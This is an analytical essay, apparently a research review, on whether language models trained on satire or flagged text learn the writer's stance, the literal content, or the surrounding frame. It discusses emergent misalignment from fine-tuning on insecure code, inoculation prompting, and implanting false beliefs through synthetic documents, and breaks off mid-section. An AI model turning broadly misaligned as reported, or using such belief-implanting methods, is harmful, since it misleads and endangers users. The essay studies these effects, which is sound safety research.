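# Whether Language Models Learn the Stance Behind Training Text or Only Its Content

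## What it would mean to learn the stance behind a text

Much of the text that language models learn from does not express what its writers believe. Novelists write villains, and comedians imitate people they despise. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained on such text learns the writer's attitude, what the words literally say, or a habit of producing such words in certain settings.

Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) is a famous text of this kind. Its narrator is a public-spirited planner with a remedy for Irish poverty. He calculates that 120,000 children are born to poor parents every year, sets 20,000 aside for breeding, and offers the other 100,000 for sale as meat at the age of one. He prices a carcass at ten shillings, compares ways of cooking it, and lists six advantages to the kingdom. After the opening pages about beggars, nearly the whole pamphlet recommends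 eating children, in an even and helpful tone. Swift held the opposite view and, according to Howard Community College's textbook chapter *Jonathan Swift*, was mocking heartless attitudes toward the poor and British policy toward the Irish.

Swift comes close to showing his own attitude in only a few places. The narrator admits that the meat will be expensive and therefore suits landlords, who "have already devoured most of the Parents". Late in the pamphlet, Swift has the narrator dismiss a list of humane proposals, forbidding anyone to talk to him of "other expedients" such as a tax on absentees, a preference for Irish goods, and some mercy from landlords towards their tenants.

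In 1961 the American literary scholar Wayne Booth introduced the term "implied author" for the author whom readers infer behind a narrator like this one. The reference article *Implied Author* (2013) defines it as the image of the author that a work evokes through signs in the text. Unlike the narrator, the implied author has no voice of its own, and "its word is the entire text". Readers reconstruct it from choices such as the narrator's tidy arithmetic and the late, dismissive list of remedies. The implied author can also differ from the real one. According to the same article, Tolstoy in his later years was much less convinced of many of his ideas than the implied authors of his books were. Some critics dismiss the concept as a construct of the reader, and the narrative theorists Kindt and Müller objected that nobody had shown how to identify the implied author of a given text. Their objection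 also applies to work on language models, because a researcher who reports that a model missed the stance of a text is relying on some reader's reconstruction of that stance.

Authorial stance is a writer's attitude to what the text says or what its characters do. Surface content is the claims, behaviour and wording themselves, apart from why they are there. In Swift's pamphlet, it includes the sums, prices and recipes. A frame is the part of a training example that shows how the rest is meant, such as a request, a warning or a label. The pamphlet has no such frame, but a textbook that introduces it as satire supplies one. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, including ones absent from training. The dispute is about what shapes a model's dispositions: authorial stance, surface content or frame.

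### What the training objective contains

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The quantity that training drives down, the loss, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

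where $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $t_{<j}$ stands for all the tokens before it, and $\theta$ for the parameters. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the loss, and a token to which it gave one in a hundred adds about 4.6.

No term in this sum represents what the author meant. A sentence about the taste of infants adds the same amount whether it is serious or a joke, as long as the model assigns it the same probability. Stance can affect training only through prediction. If somehow representing "this writer is ridiculing the speaker" helps a model predict the coming tokens, training favours that representation. It plausibly would help with Swift, because a model that represented the narrator as a sincere economist should assign a very low probability to the line about landlords devouring parents.

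Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, put this idea into mathematics. They treat a writer's beliefs as a hidden variable $w$ that is missing from the training data. A model has access only to texts $z$, whose probability averages over all the people who might have written them:

$$p(z) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w)}[\,p(z \mid w)\,]$$

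Their example is a pair of sentences about swinging swords long ago, which a legendary Viking is more likely to say than a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. People's beliefs and goals affect what they write, and therefore how probable different texts are. Merrill and colleagues prove that these probabilities are enough, in principle, to tell whether one sentence entails another. In the simplest version, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when a speaker who has just said $x$ is as likely to add $y$ as to repeat $x$.

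But the proof assumes that speakers say what they believe, and a satirist rarely does. Merrill and colleagues also estimate that testing entailment by counting sentences in a corpus would take about $10^{10}$ sentences when the sentences tested have four words and about $10^{17}$ when they have ten. The proof shows that hidden attitudes can leave recoverable traces in text, but not whether a satirist's attitude does.

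In some cases it cannot. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, start from the uncertainty about a speaker's intended meaning $M$ that remains once a listener has the utterance $U$, and split it in two:

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

Here $H(M \mid U, C)$ is the ambiguity that remains for a listener who knows the context $C$, and $I(M; C \mid U)$ is the ambiguity that only the context can resolve. Their sum limits how often any system that has only the words can recover the meaning, and more training text does not raise that limit. If a sincere bigot and a satirist would be equally likely to write the same monologue, word for word, the words leave one bit of uncertainty about whether it is sincere. Knowing where the piece appeared might remove all of that uncertainty, but a reader without that knowledge can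 be right only half the time on average.

Few real satires have as little context as that. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of the context, so a frame placed before the monologue supplies some of the missing context as text that a model can use.

Even if the stance can be recovered from the text and the model represents it, the loss does not reward the model for adopting it. The correct continuation of the pamphlet's opening is more text in the narrator's voice, including the recipes, so even a model that fully understands the mockery lowers its loss by writing as the narrator does. The loss on the pamphlet does not determine how that model will later answer an unrelated question about poor families, because many different dispositions fit the text equally well.

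### Which tokens the loss counts

Training on whole documents normally counts every token. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often counts only the assistant's tokens when the examples are chats. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives the usual formula, which multiplies each term in the sum above by 1 if the token belongs to the assistant's reply and by 0 otherwise. The model still processes the whole conversation. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), an account of building a language model for Luganda, describes a single run with 3,000 steps on all the tokens of a general corpus, followed by 1,000 steps of chat training on assistant tokens alone.

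Masking the prompt is a convention, and developers can depart from it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a setting for assistant-only loss. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) also trains the model to predict the user's instruction. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) weights the prompt and reply separately, which makes the conventional method the special case where the prompt has weight 0 and the reply has weight 1.

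The difference matters for a frame. Suppose a user asks for a monologue that ridicules a bigot, and the reply is the monologue. If the prompt is masked, the request adds nothing to the loss, so the model does not learn to write such requests. It does learn to produce the monologue *given* the request, because it predicts each token of the reply from everything before it. If the same words appear in a single document, with the request as the heading and the monologue as the text, the model also learns to predict the heading. Moving a warning from a user's message into the body of an article therefore changes the training signal as well as the layout, and a result from one kind of data may not hold for the other.

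### Understanding a text and being changed by it

Strong models can explain satire when asked to. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, gave models satirical news articles and asked, among other things, what the implied author meant. On 100 articles from the Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.94 out of 5. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between about 2.5 and 3.9 on larger samples from the same site and from The Onion. The exact scores are not very reliable, because a single model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded every answer and human annotators checked only 50, all from one of the small models. The task also presupposed that the articles were satire, which made it easier than recognizing satire unprompted. Even so, the scores suggest that a leading model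 can distinguish a mocked speaker from the writer who mocks him.

That finding is about prompts, and fine-tuning on the same material can give very different results. Putting an article in a prompt leaves the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, unchanged, while fine-tuning on the article changes them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. One of their datasets consists of invented celebrities, some of whom appear only with the name before the description, such as Daphne Barrington followed by the film she directed. The model was tested on getting from the description to the name. It was nearly always right with the whole dataset in the prompt, but its accuracy was near zero after simple fine-tuning on the same sentences.

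Two further results weaken the contrast between fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance at reversals when the facts belonged to a larger, coherent body of knowledge. It did about as well as prompting on the celebrities when Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out inferences from the data and trained on those too. The tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, and concerned facts, not stances. Still, they undercut the argument that a model able to explain Swift would, if trained on Swift, change in the direction its explanation suggests.

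### Three things a thousand monologues might do

Much of the evidence on how training on a text changes a model comes from work on two phenomena. One is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broad harmful behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced a case in which models that had learned to write insecure code also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code.

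An inoculation prompt is an instruction to show an unwanted trait, which developers add during training and remove at test time. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, preceded by the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Afterwards, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 satirical monologues, each written in the voice of a bigot the writer means to ridicule. Somebody then asks the model an ordinary question, such as whether a landlord should prefer tenants of his own religion. Three results are possible.

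- The model has become bigoted, and tells the landlord to keep the others out. This is the result to expect if models learn the content of a text whatever anyone says about it (the content view).
- The model has become critical of bigotry, and objects to the landlord's preference more firmly than it did before. This fits the idea that models learn the intent that best explains the text (the intent view). In a weaker form of the view the model merely keeps the attitudes it had, since the satirist's purpose already accounts for the ugly sentences.
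- The model writes such monologues when the setting calls for them and otherwise answers as it always did. This is what should happen if models tie the behaviour to its frame (the frame view).

All three models could reach the same loss on the 1,000 monologues, so an experimenter can distinguish them only by their behaviour on other prompts. The landlord question separates the content view from the others, but it does little to separate the frame view from the weaker form of the intent view, because both predict a decent answer. Separating those two requires a prompt that looks like the training data but lacks its satirical purpose, such as an earnest request for a speech about tenants in the same format as the satirical requests. A model that tied the behaviour to the format may well respond with a bigoted speech, while one that learned the satirist's intent should not.

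The intent view can also predict a bigoted model. If the 1,000 bigoted monologues had no frame and no telltale exaggeration, the most likely explanation for them would be a bigoted speaker. A model that infers intent well would then be expected to turn out bigoted, as the content view predicts. The frame view leaves open how broadly the model defines the setting. A model that ties the behaviour to requests for comic monologues is harmless to the landlord, but one that ties it to any question from a user behaves exactly like a model that has become a bigot.

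## The view that models learn the intent that best explains the text

On the intent view, language models learn from text by many different writers to estimate, from the words so far, what sort of person is writing and what that person wants. A reader does something similar when they recognize a disappointed customer in the opening lines of a review and guess the tone of the rest. Fine-tuning then shifts the model's starting estimate. After training on thousands of examples in which an assistant gives users vulnerable code without warning them, the model writes by default as someone who would harm users. If the same examples have an innocent explanation, this default does not change.

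### Authors hidden in text

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, made two claims that underlie this view. In predicting the next word, he argued, models sometimes form approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. These representations then influence what the model writes, much as a person's state of mind influences what that person writes. He pictured a collection of texts as the result of three steps:

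$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p(I \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p(U \mid I)$$

A writer with beliefs $B$ and desires $D$ forms an intention $I$ to communicate something and produces an utterance $U$. As in the work of Merrill and colleagues, the training data contain only $U$, not $B$, $D$ or $I$.

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles with no author labels. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input, could identify the author's type from the fifth token of a new article with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to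 the average for type A, it produced type A propositions 89% of the time.

Evidence from real text was narrower. Andreas described a 2017 network that Radford and colleagues had trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review's rating was good or bad, and raising or lowering its value made the generated reviews positive or negative. The network had learned to represent writers' attitudes, but this was an easy case because reviewers state their attitudes openly, unlike satirists, whose words contradict what they think.

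Andreas listed several reasons for caution. The experiments he surveyed had found only "narrow slices useful for specific tasks", and learning hidden variables without labels often converges on the wrong values. He suggested that annotating even a small number of documents with their authors' beliefs and goals might help. A frame that labels a monologue as satire would be one such annotation.

He also argued that when a model is trained on text by people who disagree, the beliefs it expresses in a given context belong to the authors it imitates there, and the model has none of its own. The claim that fine-tuning changes which author a model imitates by default needs further evidence.

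### From a guessed author to a changed model

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, so a model can represent them as a group, or "persona". They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on correct answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions to which plausible false answers circulate online. They then tested it on 164 other questions whose answers could not be worked out from the training examples. The share of answers that an automatic judge rated truthful rose from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers instead lowered it to 10%. Human graders found similar but smaller shifts, from 32% to 58% after training on correct answers and to 7% after training on false ones.

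Fine-tuning on a fifth of the dataset worked as well as fine-tuning on four fifths. This is easier to explain if fine-tuning mostly selects a persona the model already has than if it has to teach each fact separately.

The model might still be using shallow features. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often right and a model could improve considerably by learning to say it. On 83 questions from a different collection, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, so there is better evidence for a general shift toward untruthfulness than toward truthfulness.

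Joshi and colleagues also trained a model on synthetic arithmetic data in which they controlled which agents told the truth. Every operator had a true and a false reading, so the same operation on 3 and 2 gave 5 under one reading and 1 under the other. Each equation was tagged with the agent that produced it. Three agents appeared with all four operators, and four more appeared with only three. When two of the first three agents were reliably truthful and the other reliably untruthful, the model answered equations with the missing operator truthfully for agents that had been truthful elsewhere, and falsely for agents that had been untruthful.

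The pattern did not hold when each of the first three agents was truthful about a different pair of operators. The model then gave false answers on the missing operator even for the most truthful of the other agents. This suggests that a model can generalize from a trait only if its earlier training data contained a recognizable group of writers who had that trait. Training on insecure code would therefore make a model malicious in general only if, in the text it had already learned from, people who plant vulnerabilities resembled people who give cruel advice.

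### The same code with and without a request

Joshi and colleagues varied the answers, but testing whether models learn intent requires keeping the trained words fixed and varying the likely reason for them. The first researchers to report emergent misalignment built datasets that nearly meet this requirement, and Dubiński, Betley and colleagues reused them unchanged in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

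In the insecure-code dataset, users ask for ordinary code, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw and no warning. The secure-code dataset pairs the same requests with safe code. The third dataset, the educational control, has exactly the same replies as the insecure-code dataset, but its users ask for vulnerable code and give a legitimate purpose.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reproduces some matched pairs. In one pair, the user wants a function that copies a file's contents into a new file under a different name. The code in the reply copies the file but also gives every account on the machine permission to read, change and run the copy. In the educational version, the user is researching programming language security and asks for vulnerabilities that show a language's weaknesses, and the reply is identical, character for character.

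Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, including how to make a quick buck, what it would wish for, and what it really thinks about women and men. They sampled 100 answers to each question, had GPT-4o grade them for alignment and coherence, and excluded the incoherent ones. In Tan and colleagues' version of this test, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 50 out of 100 for alignment.

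| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary code | Code with an unannounced flaw | About 20% (GPT-4o) |
| Secure code | Ordinary code | Safe code | Near zero (GPT-4.1) |
| Educational control | Flawed code, for a legitimate purpose | The same replies as in the insecure-code dataset | Near zero (GPT-4.1) |

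Dubiński and colleagues quote the 20% figure for GPT-4o, while the near-zero rates come from seven GPT-4.1 models per dataset, each trained with a different random seed. But the contrast does not depend on the change of model. GPT-4.1 also becomes broadly misaligned after training on the insecure code, and GPT-4o models trained on the educational control gave only 0.3% misaligned answers even when the questions imitated a teacher's request, compared with 7.1% for GPT-4.1 in the same setting.

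Training on the same replies produced different results, which is a serious problem for any theory that a model simply absorbs the text it learns to produce. The researchers who built the datasets proposed that training on the educational replies does no harm because a reader can explain those replies without assuming malice.

The models trained with educational requests did not acquire the broad disposition, but they did learn the content of the replies. Tan and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models 100 coding prompts absent from training, mostly for small web applications, and had GPT-4o score how insecure the resulting code was. The educational models wrote insecure code at about the same rate as models trained on the plain insecure-code dataset.

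This result is also some evidence against the intent view. Those prompts seem to have been ordinary requests that did not ask for a vulnerability. If so, a well-meaning assistant that plants flaws only for teachers and security testers should have written safe code. The educational models remained decent on questions about money and wishes, but they still wrote insecure code, which their supposed good intentions do not explain.

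### The inference with numbers

The intent view treats the educational control as a case of explaining away, in which one cause of an observation becomes less probable once another cause accounts for it. Bayes's rule, which gives the effect of evidence on the odds between two hypotheses, shows how this would work:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{examples})}{P(\text{benign} \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{benign})} \times \prod_i \frac{P(\text{example}_i \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{example}_i \mid \text{benign})}$$

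As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one author in a thousand is malicious, so the prior odds of malice are 1 to 999. When asked for ordinary code, a malicious author writes insecure code with probability 0.5, and a benign author does so by accident with probability 0.01. Each insecure reply then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. The probability of malice is about 5% after one insecure reply, about 71% after two, and more than 99% after three.

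If the user instead asks for insecure code to test a security scanner, a benign author is as likely to comply as a malicious one. Both probabilities are 0.5, so each example multiplies the odds by 1, and they stay at 1 to 999 regardless of the number of examples.

The calculation allows only two kinds of author and leaves out careless ones, although carelessness is a more common explanation of bad code than malice. Suppose that 5% of authors are careless and write insecure code with probability 0.4. After three examples of unrequested insecure code, a careless author is about 26 times as probable as a malicious one. Malice becomes the more probable explanation only at the eighteenth example, because a malicious author writes insecure code slightly more often. Malice is therefore the best explanation of a long dataset where every reply contains a flaw, while a few flawed replies among many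 sound ones would suggest a careless programmer.

By the same arithmetic, a small difference between the authors would reverse the innocent result. If a malicious author were 1% more likely than a benign one to comply with the educational requests (a probability of 0.505 rather than 0.5), the malicious author would become the more likely explanation after about 700 examples. Giordani's comparison used 6,000 examples from each dataset. So either the two kinds of author comply with such requests at almost the same rate, or training does not accumulate weak evidence as Bayes's rule would.

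The 20% figure suggests the same about strong evidence. An ideal reasoner would be nearly certain of malice after a handful of unrequested examples, yet GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to most of the questions after a full run of training. The figure does not refute the view, since a malicious author might well hide their malice most of the time, but it fits a partial shift toward malice at least as well as a firm conclusion that the author is malicious.

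### Whether training works like this

Nothing in the training objective requires a model to weigh hypotheses about authors. Ordinary training could nevertheless approximate the inference. Suppose that the probability $p(x)$ a model gives to a text $x$ really is an average over possible authors, as in the formula from Merrill and colleagues, with weight $\pi_a$ on author $a$. If the model stores the weights as scores $s_a$ that a softmax function turns into probabilities, the slope that training follows is

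$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial s_a} = p(a \mid x) - \pi_a$$

The right-hand side is the author's probability after the example minus its probability before. For the two authors in the first calculation, one unrequested piece of insecure code gives the malicious author a push of about 0.047, and a requested one gives it none. The weights thus move in the same direction as a Bayesian update, although no part of the model reasons about motives.

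Training also changes what each author writes, in proportion to that author's probability, $p(a \mid x)$. After the first unrequested example, the benign author still has about 95% of the probability, so, other things being equal, most of this change teaches the benign author to write insecure code. The loss falls whether the model does this or switches to a malicious author, and the loss doesn't determine which should happen. The educational models of Tan and colleagues look like benign authors that have learned to write insecure code even when the request doesn't justify it.

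This calculation assumes that the model contains separable authors. The toy experiments support that assumption, but it may not hold for large models. Giordani looked for more direct evidence in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. He gave it the insecure-code and educational examples and recorded the loss on each of the first 64 tokens of the reply. For 400 examples from each dataset, he also computed the gradient (the direction in which training would move the weights) in one part of the network. Losses and gradients were similar within each dataset but often unrelated or opposed across the two, even though the replies were identical. Giordani concluded that the model was responding to the intent behind the requests.

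The opposition is weaker evidence than it seems, because Giordani subtracted the average over both datasets before comparing them. For example, the invented pairs of losses (10, 11) and (10, 9) point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.995. Subtracting their average, (10, 10), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Any consistent difference between two groups of equal size, however small, will tend to look like opposition after this step. The result shows that the request changes how the model would learn from the reply, but it doesn't show that the two datasets would push the model in opposite directions or that intent is the reason for the change.

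Giordani warns that structural differences between the datasets could produce the effect, and the differences in his examples are large. One ordinary request, for a form where users enter a short biography and other details, has 19 words, while its educational counterpart has 52. Both of the educational requests he prints end with the same note: "The code you will write intentionally contains vulnerabilities. This is for legitimate purposes only."

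The educational control changes several things besides the stated purpose. It includes an explicit request for the flaw, so the reply is obedient rather than deceptive. It also makes the flawed code easier to predict, so training has less to correct, and it adds a fixed phrase that the model could learn to associate with the behaviour. The result shows that the words around a reply can determine how broadly the effects of training on it spread, but the model inferring intent is only one possible explanation.

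Giordani explains emergent misalignment without appealing to a malicious author. He argues that training on insecure code erodes a model's earlier safety training, so that older tendencies return. In his tests, a version of Qwen that others had fine-tuned on insecure code assigned toxic replies probabilities similar to those of the base model (the version before instruction training). But its probabilities had also moved toward or past the base model's on harmless text, including correct answers from TruthfulQA, so the comparison does not isolate a loss of safety. Giordani must also explain why the same code erodes safety training so little when a user requests it. He answers that the request changes what the model learns from the code, which brings his account close to the intent view.

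Another dataset could separate some of these possibilities by keeping the same replies but having the user ask for vulnerable code in order to break into a rival's accounts. If an explicit request protects the model, training on this data should not make it broadly misaligned. If the model infers intent, it should become broadly misaligned, because a benign assistant would have refused. However, misalignment could also result from how unexpected the replies are, since a model with safety training would assign a low probability to a compliant reply.

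## The view that models learn the content whatever is said about it

The educational models wrote insecure code even for users who had not asked for it, as the content view predicts. On this view, a model trained to predict text learns which words tend to follow others. A writer's reason for including a passage affects training only through the words it leads the writer to add, and the model learns those words along with the rest. If every piece of dangerous code in the training data comes with a warning, the model learns to produce dangerous code with a warning.

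Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A person who writes that a vaccine is dangerous uses the claim, while a person who criticizes someone else for writing it only mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models of the time often missed this difference, so when they were used to detect misinformation and hate speech, they also flagged posts that rebutted it. Better prompts reduced these errors. A model could recognize every mention it reads and still learn the mentioned claim, so the content view does not depend on models making this mistake.

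### Vulnerable code marked "DO NOT USE"

In the most direct test with code, *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, separately on five datasets. Four mixed clean code with material about vulnerabilities, and the fifth contained only clean code. Enkhbayar asked each model to write functions that could easily contain a vulnerability, such as database queries, file operations and logins.

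| Training data | Outputs with vulnerable code | Outputs with warning text |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE" | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose explaining vulnerabilities, without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing references in fiction and news | 23.3% | 0% |
| Clean code only | 10.0% | 0% |

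Enkhbayar concluded that the warnings gave essentially no protection, because the model wrote vulnerable code at statistically indistinguishable rates after code with and without warnings. The prose condition also fits the content view. The model wrote vulnerable code far less often after reading an explanation of why an attack is dangerous. Such an explanation expresses the same disapproval as a warning label but contains no code to imitate.

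The evidence that models learn equally well from code with and without warnings is much weaker than it sounds. Enkhbayar does not state the number of outputs, but all six rates for vulnerable code are multiples of 1/30, which suggests 30 outputs per condition. If so, the model trained without warnings produced 25 vulnerable outputs and the model trained with them produced 23. Fisher's exact test, which Enkhbayar used, gives a p-value of about 0.75 for those counts, but with so few outputs it could easily miss a real difference. A 95% confidence interval for the warning's effect runs from a decrease of 27 percentage points to an increase of 14. The warning-trained model would have had to produce 17 or fewer vulnerable outputs (57%) for the difference to be significant at the usual threshold.

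The table shows more firmly that the warnings did not prevent learning, although they may have weakened it. The model trained on warned code produced 23 vulnerable outputs and the untrained model produced 5, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain. The increase from 5 vulnerable outputs to 10 after training on prose has a p-value of about 0.23 and could be noise. Enkhbayar also reports no repeat training runs, so nobody knows how much these rates would vary between runs.

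Every output of the warning-trained model contained the warning, although the users had made ordinary requests. Write $r$ for such a request, $w$ for an output with a warning, and $v$ for vulnerable code. The rate of vulnerable code is then

$$p(v \mid r) = p(w \mid r)\,p(v \mid r, w) + p(\neg w \mid r)\,p(v \mid r, \neg w)$$

In this model $p(w \mid r)$ was about 1, so the second term is close to zero. The 76.7% therefore measures how often the model wrote vulnerable code along with its own warning. The experiment does not estimate $p(v \mid r, \neg w)$, the rate at which the same model would write vulnerable code without the warning. The model may have learned to produce the code and warning together, rather than the code alone.

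The difference matters to users because someone who receives a function marked "DO NOT USE" at least knows not to run it. It also matters to the dispute, because a model imitating a security teacher would produce the same output if it failed to detect that this user wanted working code. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by preventing the model from writing the warning and again counting how often it writes bad code. A rate that stayed near 77% would support the strong form of the content view, while a fall towards 17% would mean that the model had learned to write bad code only as a labelled example.

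Enkhbayar describes the model as completing a rigid pattern in which vulnerable code follows the warning with near-certainty. But if all 30 outputs had a warning and only 23 had vulnerable code, the warnings in about seven outputs described flaws that the code didn't have.

Enkhbayar tested the fine-tuned models only on code, so the results do not conflict with the educational control, where the models wrote insecure code but gave decent answers about everything else. In both cases, the models carried a narrow habit over to requests that did not call for it. Enkhbayar's tests do not show whether training on code that came with warnings would also make a model broadly malicious.

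As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of this experiment on a larger model. A related result comes from prompting. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) compares four ways of making models write safer code. Showing a model insecure snippets as examples to avoid worked worst, and for JavaScript it increased the number of samples with weaknesses by an average of 5.6%. Apparently, a bad example can make similar code more likely even when the prompt includes an instruction to avoid it. However, the prompting experiment did not change the models' weights.

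### Shared features for warning and doing

Enkhbayar also looked for an explanation inside a model, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the model's internal activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as a language or a type of code. Enkhbayar reasoned that if a model distinguished warning about a vulnerability from writing one, the two should activate different features.

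Enkhbayar analysed Gemma-2-2B using an autoencoder that other researchers had built, with about 16,000 features at layer 20. Feature 8684, which a public catalogue associates with code execution, reached values of 150 to 180 on vulnerable code both with and without a warning, but stayed below 20 on secure code. It was one of 11 features, out of 47 candidates, that passed a statistical filter for false discoveries. Enkhbayar also trained a linear probe on vulnerable outputs without warnings, and it assigned 100% confidence to the outputs with warnings. Enkhbayar concluded that the model treats describing a vulnerability and implementing it as the same operation.

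A shared feature is weak evidence that the model ignores the warning. The same code appears in both contexts, so a feature that responds to the code should be active in both, even in a model that fully understands the warning. To show that the model ignores it, an experimenter would need to find that no other feature distinguishes the two contexts.

A more serious problem is that the probe also assigned a confidence of 0.99 to *safe* outputs that began with code, and only about 0.10 to vulnerable outputs that began with a sentence of conversation. It seems to have detected how a reply opens rather than whether the code is vulnerable. Its confidence about the warned outputs is therefore weak evidence of how the model represents them.

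Interventions also left it unclear whether the suspected features cause the behaviour. Setting four of them to zero while the model wrote left the rate of vulnerable code at 88%, and suppressing feature 8684 also had no significant effect. Enkhbayar took this as a sign that the behaviour is spread across many parts of the network, and fine-tuning with the identified features held at zero did reduce the rate to 0%. But the interventions during writing would also have failed if these features did not cause the behaviour. In a test of system prompts, telling the model that security does not matter raised the rate from 7% to 20%. Enkhbayar does not explain why the starting rates of 88% and 7% differ from each other and from the 76.7% in the main experiment. The analysis also concerns Gemma, while the behavioural results come from Llama.

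### False documents that declare themselves false

Work on facts provides much stronger evidence for the content view. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is more than 20 times the size of Enkhbayar's model. They trained it with synthetic document fine-tuning, which uses generated articles, papers and textbook chapters that present a chosen claim as true. For each false claim, they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

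The 24 claims varied in plausibility. Some were false reports of recent events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others were technical falsehoods that sound reasonable, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The egregious ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues counted a claim as believed only if the model did more than repeat it. After training a model on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), they asked it to write software for a smart oven and checked which temperature it assumed. They also told models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. The models still treated most of the implanted claims as true.

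They then repeated the training with frames that told the model the material was false. They removed the role-play instruction before testing.

| Frame added during training | Position | Effect on belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence calling the text "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false" | Top of each document | Lower for egregious claims, little or no change for the rest |
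| The same sentence, with a summary of the false account and pointers to the false parts | Top of each document | Lower for egregious claims, little or no change for the rest |
| A line calling it a fake document from "Makebelievistan" | Top of each document | Lower for egregious claims only |
| A notice that the information is false | Start of the user's message or the assistant's reply, in chats | Lower for egregious claims only, slightly more so in the user's message |
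| A summary of the false account and an instruction to pretend it is true | Top of each document | Prevented belief in egregious claims, and lowered belief substantially when the model had to compare the true and false accounts |
| The false account, labelled as false, and an instruction to pretend it is true | System prompt of each chat | Prevented belief in every group of claims |

When Slocum and colleagues asked models directly whether the labelled documents were trustworthy, the models detected the disclaimers and identified the documents as false. Yet training on the same documents made them believe the plausible claims. As in the experiments on invented celebrities by Lampinen and colleagues, a model's ability to work something out from a text in its prompt did not determine what it learned from training on that text.

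Other cues about the source had just as little effect. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and belief hardly changed. The original Llama model rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written but still came to believe them. Making the documents more consistent with one another and more direct in stating the claim strengthened belief considerably.

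Training implanted the claims at least as firmly in larger models as in smaller ones, across several model families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The documents in those tests had no disclaimers, so the results do not show whether a warning would be more effective with larger models.

Disclaimers may have had little effect on plausible claims partly because Slocum and colleagues used so many documents. In a separate test, 10,000 documents were enough to produce high belief in the more plausible claims on direct questions, and the main runs used 40,000. If a disclaimer cancelled half the effect of every document, the main runs would still have the effect of 20,000 documents, and belief would look almost unchanged. Egregious claims needed more documents, so the same loss would be easier to see with them. A fairer test would use about as many documents as a model needs to begin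 believing the claim.

### A later test with stronger labels

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B. One set of about 10,000 documents reported that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another described an invented dentist in Portland. In the marked versions, long notices before and after each document denied its contents in phrases such as "wholly imaginary from beginning to end". Penman then measured how often the fine-tuned model treated the claims as false.

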